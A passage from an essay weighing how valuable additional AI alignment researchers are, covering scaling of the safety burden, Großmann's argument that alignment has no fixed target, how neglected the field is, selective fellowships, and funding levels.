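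An exponent α above 1 could raise or lower the value of another researcher. A method that cuts the burden by 10% saves more work on a larger model, and when α is 1.2 the saving grows 16-fold each time the model grows tenfold. Researchers who find such methods, or who lower α itself, would become more valuable as models grew. But if the burden became too large for developers to reach the safety target at all, a 10% saving might make no difference to what they released.

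None of this measures how many researchers are needed. A method that needs ten times the computing may need no more researchers, and it may need fewer if AI agents do the extra training runs. The number of researchers would have to rise with the computing only if each new size of model failed in new ways that people had to understand.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that alignment has no fixed target. People disagree about what AI systems should do, their values change, and the systems themselves may help to change them. Even with an agreed target, no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet it in every situation, and systems that each behave well may still cause harm together. The 80,000 Hours formula uses the share of a problem that researchers solve, and if he is right, alignment has no fixed total from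 which to calculate that share.

Großmann's argument weakens the case for more researchers less than it seems to. He accepts that people can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions, and the impossibility results he cites concern the worst case. Police work never finishes either, and cities still have to decide how many officers to hire. The value of adding one more person to such work depends on how much harm that person prevents this year, which a long history of past work doesn't by itself reduce.

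### Is alignment still neglected?

People who think alignment research is still neglected can point to the field's size. Even by generous estimates of the number at companies and universities, only a few thousand people work on a problem that could affect everyone, and some areas have fewer than a dozen. The technical field has been doubling every three or four years, growing much more slowly than the systems it studies. Commercial incentives may also draw effort to the wrong places. A company has more reason to stop its model from insulting customers than to study a failure that would appear only in systems more capable than any it sells.

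The opposing case begins with those same incentives. Ben Garfinkel has used the example of a cleaning robot trained only to remove dust, which might throw away dusty valuables or tear open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its makers would have to solve part of the alignment problem before they had a product, even if they had never heard of the field. The figure of "400 people" in AI safety in 2022 does not include engineers like these, and it is now out of date.

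If a fellowship rejects 97 of every 100 applicants, the person it accepts mostly displaces someone nearly as good. A typical new applicant therefore looks more replaceable than one would expect in a field of 600 researchers. But fellowships are selective partly because mentors are scarce, and there could still be a very large number of unsolved problems. An experienced research manager who joins the field may find very few others with the same skills.

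The new donations have not yet changed much because most of the shares are still locked up. A field can also attract enough money while it still has too few people. If funders offer $720 million a year before there are enough researchers to spend it on, the marginal dollar will do little while the marginal mentor will do a great deal. Both sides of this argument will then be able to cite figures that support them.
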